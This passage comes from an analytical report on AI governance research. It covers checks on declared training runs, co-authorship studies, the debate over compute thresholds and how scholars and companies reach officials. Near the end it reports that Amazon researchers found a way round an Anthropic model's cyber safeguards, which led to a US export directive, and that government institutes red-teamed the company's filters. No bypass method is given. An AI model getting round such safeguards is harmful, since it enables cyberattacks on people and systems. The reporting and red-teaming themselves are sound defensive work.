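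The field has since moved from listing problems to ranking and building solutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) does something similar for the period when people are using a trained model. A second person who checked its ratings had the most trouble with a method that reveals a model's written reasoning, because being able to see the reasoning doesn't mean it can be trusted.

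Reuel and Casper's laboratory at the Belfer Center has published a report on how the first major AI-aided terrorist attack might happen, with nine predictions and two scenarios. The report draws on three years of criminal misuse and on the state of safety science, a method that a governance scholar could also have used.

Companies seem less interested in this middle ground. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and credited each institution by its share of the authors. About 20% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 14% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

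### Checking a claim about a training run

Suppose a treaty bans training AI on certain data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, and a company declares exactly how it trained its latest model. An inspector wants to know whether the declaration is true. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method for checking scientists' training runs that the inspector could adapt:

1. The company divides the run into short segments. For each segment it saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at the start and end, and records which data it used in between.
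2. It publishes a digital fingerprint of these records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. A random draw then picks a few segments for checking. Since the draw happens after the company has published the fingerprint, the company can't know in advance which segments to get right.
4. The inspector loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the company's end weights.

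If the run has 10,000 segments and the inspector checks 60 of them, she repeats 0.6% of the work, which costs about $600,000 for a $100 million run. Her chance of drawing at least one faked segment is 95% if the company faked 5% of them, 45% if it faked 1%, and 0.6% if it faked only one.

Whether checking a small sample is good enough depends on the rule. A company that understates the size of its training run has to hide a lot of computing, so a small sample may well expose it. But a company that secretly trains on a few virus genomes may need to falsify only one segment, which a small sample could miss. The treaty's drafters need to know this before they choose what to ban.

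The inspector also has to tolerate small differences, because two sets of chips rarely produce exactly the same numbers. If one honest segment in 1,000 fell outside her tolerance, about 6% of honest companies would fail at least one of 60 checks. A treaty that treated every mismatch as a violation would falsely accuse those companies, so it needs a procedure for ambiguous results, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also discusses.

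Even a perfect match leaves two loopholes. The company might sell a different model from the one it declared. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses this with a check that rejects the final weights if they don't belong to the recorded run. The company might also have done a second, secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory for inspectors to compare with the declared run. It rates this as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

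An inspector checking the training needs the company's data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets and which a rival government would very much want. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating the training segments in a data centre that both sides trust. Engineers can design this data centre, but choosing its location, its staff and the penalty for refusing entry is closer to the work of people who study arms inspections. In this example, governance scholars and technical researchers clearly have different knowledge, and neither group could write a workable treaty alone.

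### Who writes with whom

Joint papers are the easiest kind of cooperation to count. The largest relevant study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), compares AI safety with AI ethics rather than with governance.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then a language model, to narrow these to 6,442 relevant papers. After scoring each paper on how far its keywords leaned towards safety or ethics, and each author based on their papers, they linked co-authors in a network of 4,564 people, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

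In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp, significantly more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random or rewired the links. They describe the 83.1% as links between authors who work exclusively on one side, but that can't be right under their definitions. A joint paper counts towards both authors' scores, so co-authors from opposite sides would both have mixed records, and no link between exclusive authors could cross the camps. They presumably put each author in the camp that most of their work fell into. By their count, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, so the camps are less closed than the 83.1% suggests.

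The evidence that a few people hold the field together is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Any network with a few very prolific authors would give a similar result. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. But the share was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15%, so ethics authors were slightly more likely to be that close to a safety author than to one another.

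Roytburg and Miller's study is an imperfect substitute for a study of governance scholars. It lists "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics keywords and "AI arms race" as a safety keyword, so a typical paper on AI arms races would count as mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, counted work from GovAI and RAND as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, preprints and institutes' reports, where governance scholars publish much of their work.

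Nobody seems to have made the same coauthorship map for governance scholars and alignment researchers. Anyone who does will need to add reports and preprints, classify people by the main subject of their work, and put those who do technical AI governance in a separate category. If governance scholars wrote mostly with one another, that would support the view that they are a separate community, whereas writing as often with alignment researchers would support the single-community view. If nearly all the links between the groups ran through people in technical AI governance, they would be the brokers, rather than governance scholars in general.

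An analyst counting co-authorship links also has to decide how to treat papers with long author lists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* has 33 authors, who form 528 pairs, as many as 528 two-author papers would produce. One such paper could make two separate groups look like one. The paper also states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of all its contents, except for Reuel and Bucknall, so many of those 528 links may represent little more than a few comments on a draft. Giving each paper the same total weight, however many authors it has, would remove most of the distortion.

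## Compute thresholds: how governance scholars responded to contrary evidence

Compute thresholds are the right case for Haas's test of whether experts give up a policy when evidence undermines the belief behind it. Scholars published their reasons for these thresholds in 2024. Since then, the European Union and California have put the thresholds into force, and the evidence against them has grown much stronger.

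### The belief behind the policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to AI. Governments struggle to control data and algorithms because people can copy them and send them anywhere. Compute is easier to control because it comes from chips, which are physical objects. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a government can detect it. A government can also deny chips to people it distrusts, count the operations the chips perform, and act through the few companies that dominate key steps in chipmaking.

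Sastry and colleagues concluded that governments could use compute to see who was building advanced AI, to influence what got built and to enforce rules. The possible mechanisms they discussed ranged from compulsory reports on large training runs to physical limits on how many chips a customer could connect. An appendix compares compute with uranium.

Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, four at GovAI and four at Cambridge. The authors included Bengio, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the economist Diane Coyle, so governance scholars were not the only ones who held the causal belief. It is less clear whether the authors shared a policy enterprise, because the paper says they differed significantly on which of the mechanisms, if any, were desirable.

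The case for a compute threshold depends on a second belief, that the models trained with the most compute are the most dangerous. If small models were as dangerous as large ones, a government could count every operation perfectly and still learn very little about which models are dangerous. Governance scholars took this belief from technical research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Most of the contrary evidence concerns this second belief.

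### Counting the operations

A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

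In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI paper, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training the example model would take about 640 of these chips running for a year, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute would cost $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices.

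| Rule | Threshold | Example model, as a share of it | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | 63% | Notifying the Commission, evaluations, measures against systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with enforcement since August |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | 6.3% | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
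| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | 6.3% | Incident reports and, for developers with revenue above $500 million, a published safety framework | In force since January |

Exceeding the EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as risky on other grounds. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The EU also amended the Act this year, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judges the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mostly gave Brussels more time.

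The American order may never have applied to a finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, reports that no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. California then adopted the same threshold. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

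### How a capable model can stay below the line

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order, would have taken about 10^25 by January 2026.

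Developers also improve models after pre-training, the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although the extra training usually takes only about 1% as many operations as pre-training. With a gain of that size, the example model would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations. It would remain below the European threshold but might perform like a model above the American one.

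Distillation is another route, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's output. The law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student can be nearly as capable while using fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission could still classify the student by its test results, but a law with only a compute threshold would not cover it.

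A model can also become more capable after training by computing for longer each time someone uses it. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 5% of its attempts, and the user can easily check which ones work. With 60 attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60), yet the training compute hasn't changed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this harder to control. The writer Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Fine-tuning the example model for a harmful purpose would therefore take at most 6.3 × 10^22 operations, which is about what 330 of the older chips do in a week and roughly 1/160 of the European threshold.

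### Hooker's criticism

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known technical critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the American criteria, and she took this to show that the order rested on a belief about future models and did little about the harms of existing ones.

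Her employer, Cohere, had a stake in the question because it sells AI models, but anyone can check the argument without trusting the company. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, was milder than the essay it drew on. It suggested thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of choosing which models to scrutinize.

### The defence: only a first filter

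Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in the August 2024 revision of their paper. They said she had raised relevant challenges but that her paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They also conceded much of her point, calling compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and citing her in support. Compute predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

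Governance scholars replied that a crude measure is good enough for an initial filter. A company that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full risk assessment. Compute suits this purpose because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

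Other GovAI scholars held the same view. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, says that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Some technical researchers agreed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and another computer scientist, accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk but says that making developers register large models would do little harm. It argues that until governments can evaluate models well themselves, cost and compute thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available".

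The filter argument deals well with harmless models above the threshold, which the second stage can clear, but not with dangerous models below it, which never reach that stage. Suppose 100 new models include ten dangerous ones. A high threshold might catch five models, four of them dangerous, so testers would have only one harmless model to clear but would never see six dangerous ones. A lower threshold might catch 40 models, nine of them dangerous. It would miss only one dangerous model, but testers would have eight times as many models to examine. So evidence that leading models fall below the threshold would refute Heim and Koessler, but evidence that compute is an imprecise measure does not.

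### What happened to the forecasts

Heim and Koessler also made predictions, which is unusual in policy papers and makes theirs easier to judge. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because later stages used so little compute.

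In September 2024, a month after their revision, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had already concluded that thresholds would probably be ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he raised a second problem, that developers might spread a training run over several sites. This threatens the first belief as well as the second, because governments will find it harder to detect a run that doesn't take place in one enormous data centre. He still thought the American threshold had been a plausible first draft, because its main purpose was to get a few large companies talking to the government.

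Supporters of compute thresholds could answer that the most capable language models had so far been the ones trained with the most compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, published figures that count against this answer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer, and they included models that advanced the frontier of AI ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that better algorithms had produced much of the recent gain, and that progress might speed up as AI did more of the algorithm research. In his view, a rule based only on 10^26 operations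 could miss capable models, and it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

The figures cover most but not all of this year's Claude models, and Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26, as a commenter pointed out under backslashN's (2026) *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the figures. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If both are right, two companies at the frontier can differ more than tenfold in how much compute they use. That would not quite refute Heim and Koessler's forecast, which concerned improvements after pre-training and not better algorithms in general, but it would still be the kind of miss that a filter can't correct.

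Many proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. The forum post also concludes that if 10^25 operations were enough, a cluster of about 1,000 older chips could train such a model in a year, so inspectors would have to watch far more places. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research, and chips remain easier to find than algorithms.

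McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that made thresholds plausible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published the same day, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set common limits partly by pre-training loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pre-training loss also does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has the same weakness. The EU and California also count compute from later stages.

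### Which supporters changed their minds

In February 2024, five months before Hooker's essay, Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress and dangerous low-compute models among the limits of their idea. They also recommended that governments revisit the controls periodically. The earliest supporters therefore did not add these caveats in response to her criticism.

From then on, most supporters defended a narrower version of the policy. Pistillo and Villalobos called thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" tool and examined ways developers could get around them. Pistillo had also co-written the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, keeps thresholds as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and calls for a panel of experts to revise them regularly.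 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned, likewise treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

By November 2026, some people close to the original idea of compute thresholds were working on broader rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's law that two GovAI scholars helped write, treats which companies the law should cover as a design choice that the state still has to make. Hadfield, a main author of the 2024 compute paper, was one of four experts who advised on California's new proposals. The proposals would set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting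 even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, the updated FRONTIER Act bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Rules for all developers, and rules about what AI does inside a company, depend much less on the size of a single training run. But a state report that Hadfield advised on is not a statement of her views, and it doesn't amount to an admission that thresholds failed.

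The company Anthropic proposed the clearest change to the threshold itself. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects that a threshold 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models would burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. A revenue test like California's would exempt many smaller developers, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

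### Did they pass Haas's test?

Heim and Koessler said in advance what would count against their position, which lobbyists rarely do. They wrote that compute would become a less useful measure if scaling laws stopped holding or if pre-training contributed less to a model's final capabilities, and that regulators should then add other measures, such as capability tests. The stages after pre-training have clearly become more important, and regulators who followed this advice would now be relying more on tests. In that respect the scholars did narrow a policy as its causal basis weakened, or at least described beforehand how they would.

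The belief that weakened was mostly the link between compute and a model's abilities, which governance scholars had taken from technical researchers. Some of those researchers are now qualifying it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how well governance scholars follow technical findings than of whether they have expertise of their own.

Governance scholars' own expertise bears on a different assumption, that governments would keep the threshold up to date. Heim and Koessler thought officials should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needed changing. The EU gave the Commission the power to amend its threshold without passing a new law. In California, by contrast, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to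 adjust the definition of a covered developer, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It is risky to recommend that a legislature adopt a threshold that needs frequent revision, and people who study institutions should have seen that problem sooner than anyone. They wrote at length about updating thresholds but less about what to do if nobody updates them.

A less flattering account of the same record is that governance scholars have built research and careers on compute, a policy tool that outsiders can use without access to a company's models, and so have reasons to keep it. GovAI's November 2026 announcement of its Washington office lists "some of the earliest work" on compute governance among GovAI's achievements. The defence of thresholds has also become difficult to disprove. Supporters who describe a threshold as only a first filter can accept any evidence that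 it is crude, and those who describe it as only the best measure available can keep defending it until somebody finds a better one that is as easy to obtain and available as early.

Vested interest explains the tone of the reply to Hooker better than it explains the rest of the response. Supporters of compute thresholds published the idea's weaknesses early, and Pistillo and Villalobos explained how to get around thresholds. Opinion also didn't divide by profession. The computer scientists Casper and Krueger defended thresholds for modest purposes, while Ball, who works on policy, gave up on them for nearly all other purposes. Vested interest would also lead us to expect Anthropic, which has to obey the rules, to resist a lower threshold, but it asked for one.

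Still, no forecast error has yet led the main academic supporters of compute thresholds to abandon them, though the strongest contrary evidence was only one day old on 5 December 2026. It would be useful to ask Heim, Koessler and their colleagues how many frontier models would have to fall below a threshold before they stopped recommending one. Officials could hold them to a specific number. If they answered only that the threshold should be lower, officials would need to ask again after the next improvement in training.

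## Who reaches officials, and with what effect

Institutes mostly report their access, meaning how often officials hear from them. Influence is harder to show, because it means that officials did something they would not otherwise have done. Suppose the governance scholar who supports the deception-test bill testifies for it and the bill becomes law. She clearly had access, but to show influence, somebody would have to find, say, a clause that senators added after her testimony and that nobody had proposed before.

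### Government jobs and training

Some scholars reach officials by taking government jobs themselves. Before taking over RAND in July 2022, Jason Matheny directed the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, was CSET's founding director and led White House policy on technology and national security, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). At the White House he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month.

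Buchanan played a large part in the Biden administration's limits on exporting advanced chips to China, but he did so as an official. The White House might have ignored the same advice in a CSET report. The Trump administration later rescinded a Biden-era rule on chip exports, though other controls remain.

Critics of such moves point to the money behind them. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic, which later urged Trump's officials to keep the chip controls. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so agreement between a donor and an official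 doesn't show that the donor caused it.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work (Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). In October 2023 RAND received $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*), and he assigned part of it to a training programme in technology policy.

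GovAI has built its Washington office partly around training. It ran a full-time, three-month fellowship for 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. It also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. Three cohorts have completed the course, and a fourth will finish this month. GovAI hopes to have dozens of researchers on US policy but has only five. For now, its training programs therefore probably give it more contacts in government than its research staff could make alone.

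GovAI's announcement mentions no law or rule that changed because of this work. That is not surprising for a new programme, and Dafoe had guessed that most of the value of governance research lies in things like competence and contacts. But outsiders can't yet tell whether the training has had any effect beyond the graduates' careers. It would be useful to ask graduates a few years after the course what they have drafted and whether the course changed it.

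### Testimony, contracts and comments

The witnesses at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on advanced technologies on 19 September 2023 were Gregory Allen of CSIS, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director (*Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). All three came from policy institutes, and none came from an AI company or an alignment laboratory.

RAND can also reach officials through commissioned work. Matheny told a House committee that RAND managed four federally funded research centres for national and homeland security. A commissioned report has a guaranteed reader in the agency that requested it, but the agency also chooses the question. A scholar who thinks the question is the wrong one may find it easier to say so in a foundation-funded report.

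Institutes also comment on draft policies and answer agencies' requests for advice. GovAI was sending comments to federal agencies by 2022. In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) told the White House science office that it could learn from cybersecurity, where organisations expect unknown weaknesses and prepare for incidents. Comments are weak evidence of access, since almost anybody can send one. But where an agency publishes both a draft and a final rule, an outsider can check whether the text changed in the direction the comment recommended, which is rarely possible after a private briefing.

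### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND reportedly helped shape Executive Order 14110, the compute-threshold order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. This is the most prominent reported case of a governance institute shaping a government's text. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, a letter accusing RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order.

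Cruz relied largely on Politico's reporting that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and worked especially on the section requiring developers to report to the government. Alstott's title at the hearing was senior information scientist. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023).

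RAND disputed the scale of its role. Its spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. Both sides agree that RAND had access but disagree about how much of the final text came from it.

The match between the testimony and the order doesn't show how much RAND influenced the order. RAND may already have sent its drafts when Alstott testified, six weeks before Biden signed, so the two could be similar because the same people had worked on both. The White House could also have wanted reporting rules before it spoke to RAND. To measure RAND's influence, a historian would have to compare drafts of the order from before and after RAND's text arrived.

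Cruz also objected to RAND's connections. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five trustees on the body that oversees Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year. Cruz thought the order protected established AI companies. He went too far in calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of those companies, since Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Still, an official who receives draft rules from an institute should know that its president helps oversee a company the rules will cover.

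### Access since 2025

After Trump revoked the order in January 2025, different institutes had the easiest route into the executive branch. The French research institute Ifri (2025) reports that the Heritage Foundation, the America First Policy Institute and the Claremont Institute, all nationalist and conservative, supplied many of the new administration's officials. RAND still had access to Congress, and in March 2025 its researcher Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

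According to an insider who spoke to the newsletter Statecraft, an invitation inside the White House often depends on whether colleagues think a person knows the subject and can be useful. The insider also said that work there runs on very short timescales, and that the chief of staff looks about ten days ahead. An institute that takes six months to write a report will struggle with that schedule unless it already has the right one.

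Company leaders can reach the president much faster. In May 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke to Trump between a Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Trump postponed a planned order on AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump said he hadn't liked parts of it. The timing suggests that the calls influenced him, though he may have already disliked the order.

He signed a version on 2 June, asking companies to share new models with the government before release, for up to 30 days. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the order divided the testing among security agencies and did not give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's specialist AI testers. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that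 staff cuts had already destroyed decades of cybersecurity expertise in government, and that the Treasury, which gained a leading role, lacks the knowledge for it. Officials who had lost expert colleagues would have had more use for outside advice, but they may not have asked for it.

### How technical researchers reach governments

Technical researchers have several ways to reach officials without going through governance scholars. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads, after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, so it had an official audience before it was written. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio also testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on alignment, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

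Open letters reach many more people, but their effect is harder to trace. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to consider such weapons at the United Nations, so the letter can't have put them on the agenda. Belfield credits AI researchers more broadly with helping to start and sustain those talks, but the talks had produced no ban by 2020.

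Technical researchers can also put pressure on AI companies as employees, which think tank scholars cannot do. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed such successes partly to a shortage of AI researchers, whom companies needed to keep. That bargaining power may be shrinking. Anthropic says that AI now performs a growing share of its research tasks, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers this autumn suggests that companies are willing to lose some researchers.

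Government AI institutes provide the closest contact. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. They found weaknesses, and Anthropic's engineers used the findings to improve the filters. This is a fairly clear case of influence, although the account is Anthropic's own and it was the government that influenced the company. The two sides didn't need an intermediary because both employed people who could understand the results.

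### Which scientists international organisations cite

Citations are a way to measure contact between researchers and policymakers on a larger scale. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) examines 230,737 papers that international organisations such as the World Bank cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. The study links a database of policy documents to a database of academic papers, then sorts the papers into 23 fields based on which papers cite one another.

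Credit for each paper was divided equally among its authors, and the authors in each field were ranked by total credit. In climate modelling, the top 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's cited authors, accounted for 30% of the cited papers. In data science and AI, it took the top 3.5% to reach the same share, so credit was much less concentrated.

They also mapped co-authorship among the 300 most cited authors in each field. The climate modellers formed one tight cluster, whereas data science and AI had no clear core. Even so, the leading authors in all 23 fields, including AI, wrote together more than chance would predict.

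A further test suggests that prominence itself attracts citations. Asatani and colleagues matched 2,450 climate papers by top-ranked authors with papers on very similar subjects by other scientists. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the top-ranked authors' papers and 28.1% of the others. Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers might explain the gap; 97 of the 258 leading climate modellers had written for the IPCC. But the leading authors may also have written better papers, which a comparison of abstracts wouldn't detect.

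If AI has no comparable group of prominent advisers, officials can't find the field's leading experts just by looking for recurring names, as Haas suggested for expert communities. They may hear a wider range of views, but they will have to work harder to learn which ones most researchers share, so brokers will have more to do.

The study is weak evidence about governance scholars because it covers "data science and AI", a much broader field than AI governance, and its data end in 2023. It also leaves out most reports by institutes such as GovAI and RAND, private conversations, and every national government. A citation doesn't show influence, since the organisation may have chosen its policy before citing the work.

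### The directive of 12 June 2026

Officials urgently needed expert advice in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a powerful model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, as Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. A source told Reuters that Jassy was not the only technology leader to raise concerns (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US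 government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

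Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department had not consulted other agencies through a formal review and did not have to. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

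According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with the directive. If Anthropic's account is accurate, officials either had other evidence or gave CAISI's opinion little weight. CAISI had access in either case, but its influence on the decision is unclear.

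The advice on public record before the directive came from Amazon's researchers and executives and from Anthropic. No governance scholar or independent alignment researcher is on record as having advised the government on it, though officials may have consulted some privately. Anthropic asked one outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, to assess Amazon's paper before the controls took effect. She later wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

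Moussouris and other security experts then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they argued that the bypass had only let users review code for flaws, which other available models could also do. Anthropic's tests supported this. All eight other models it tried, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

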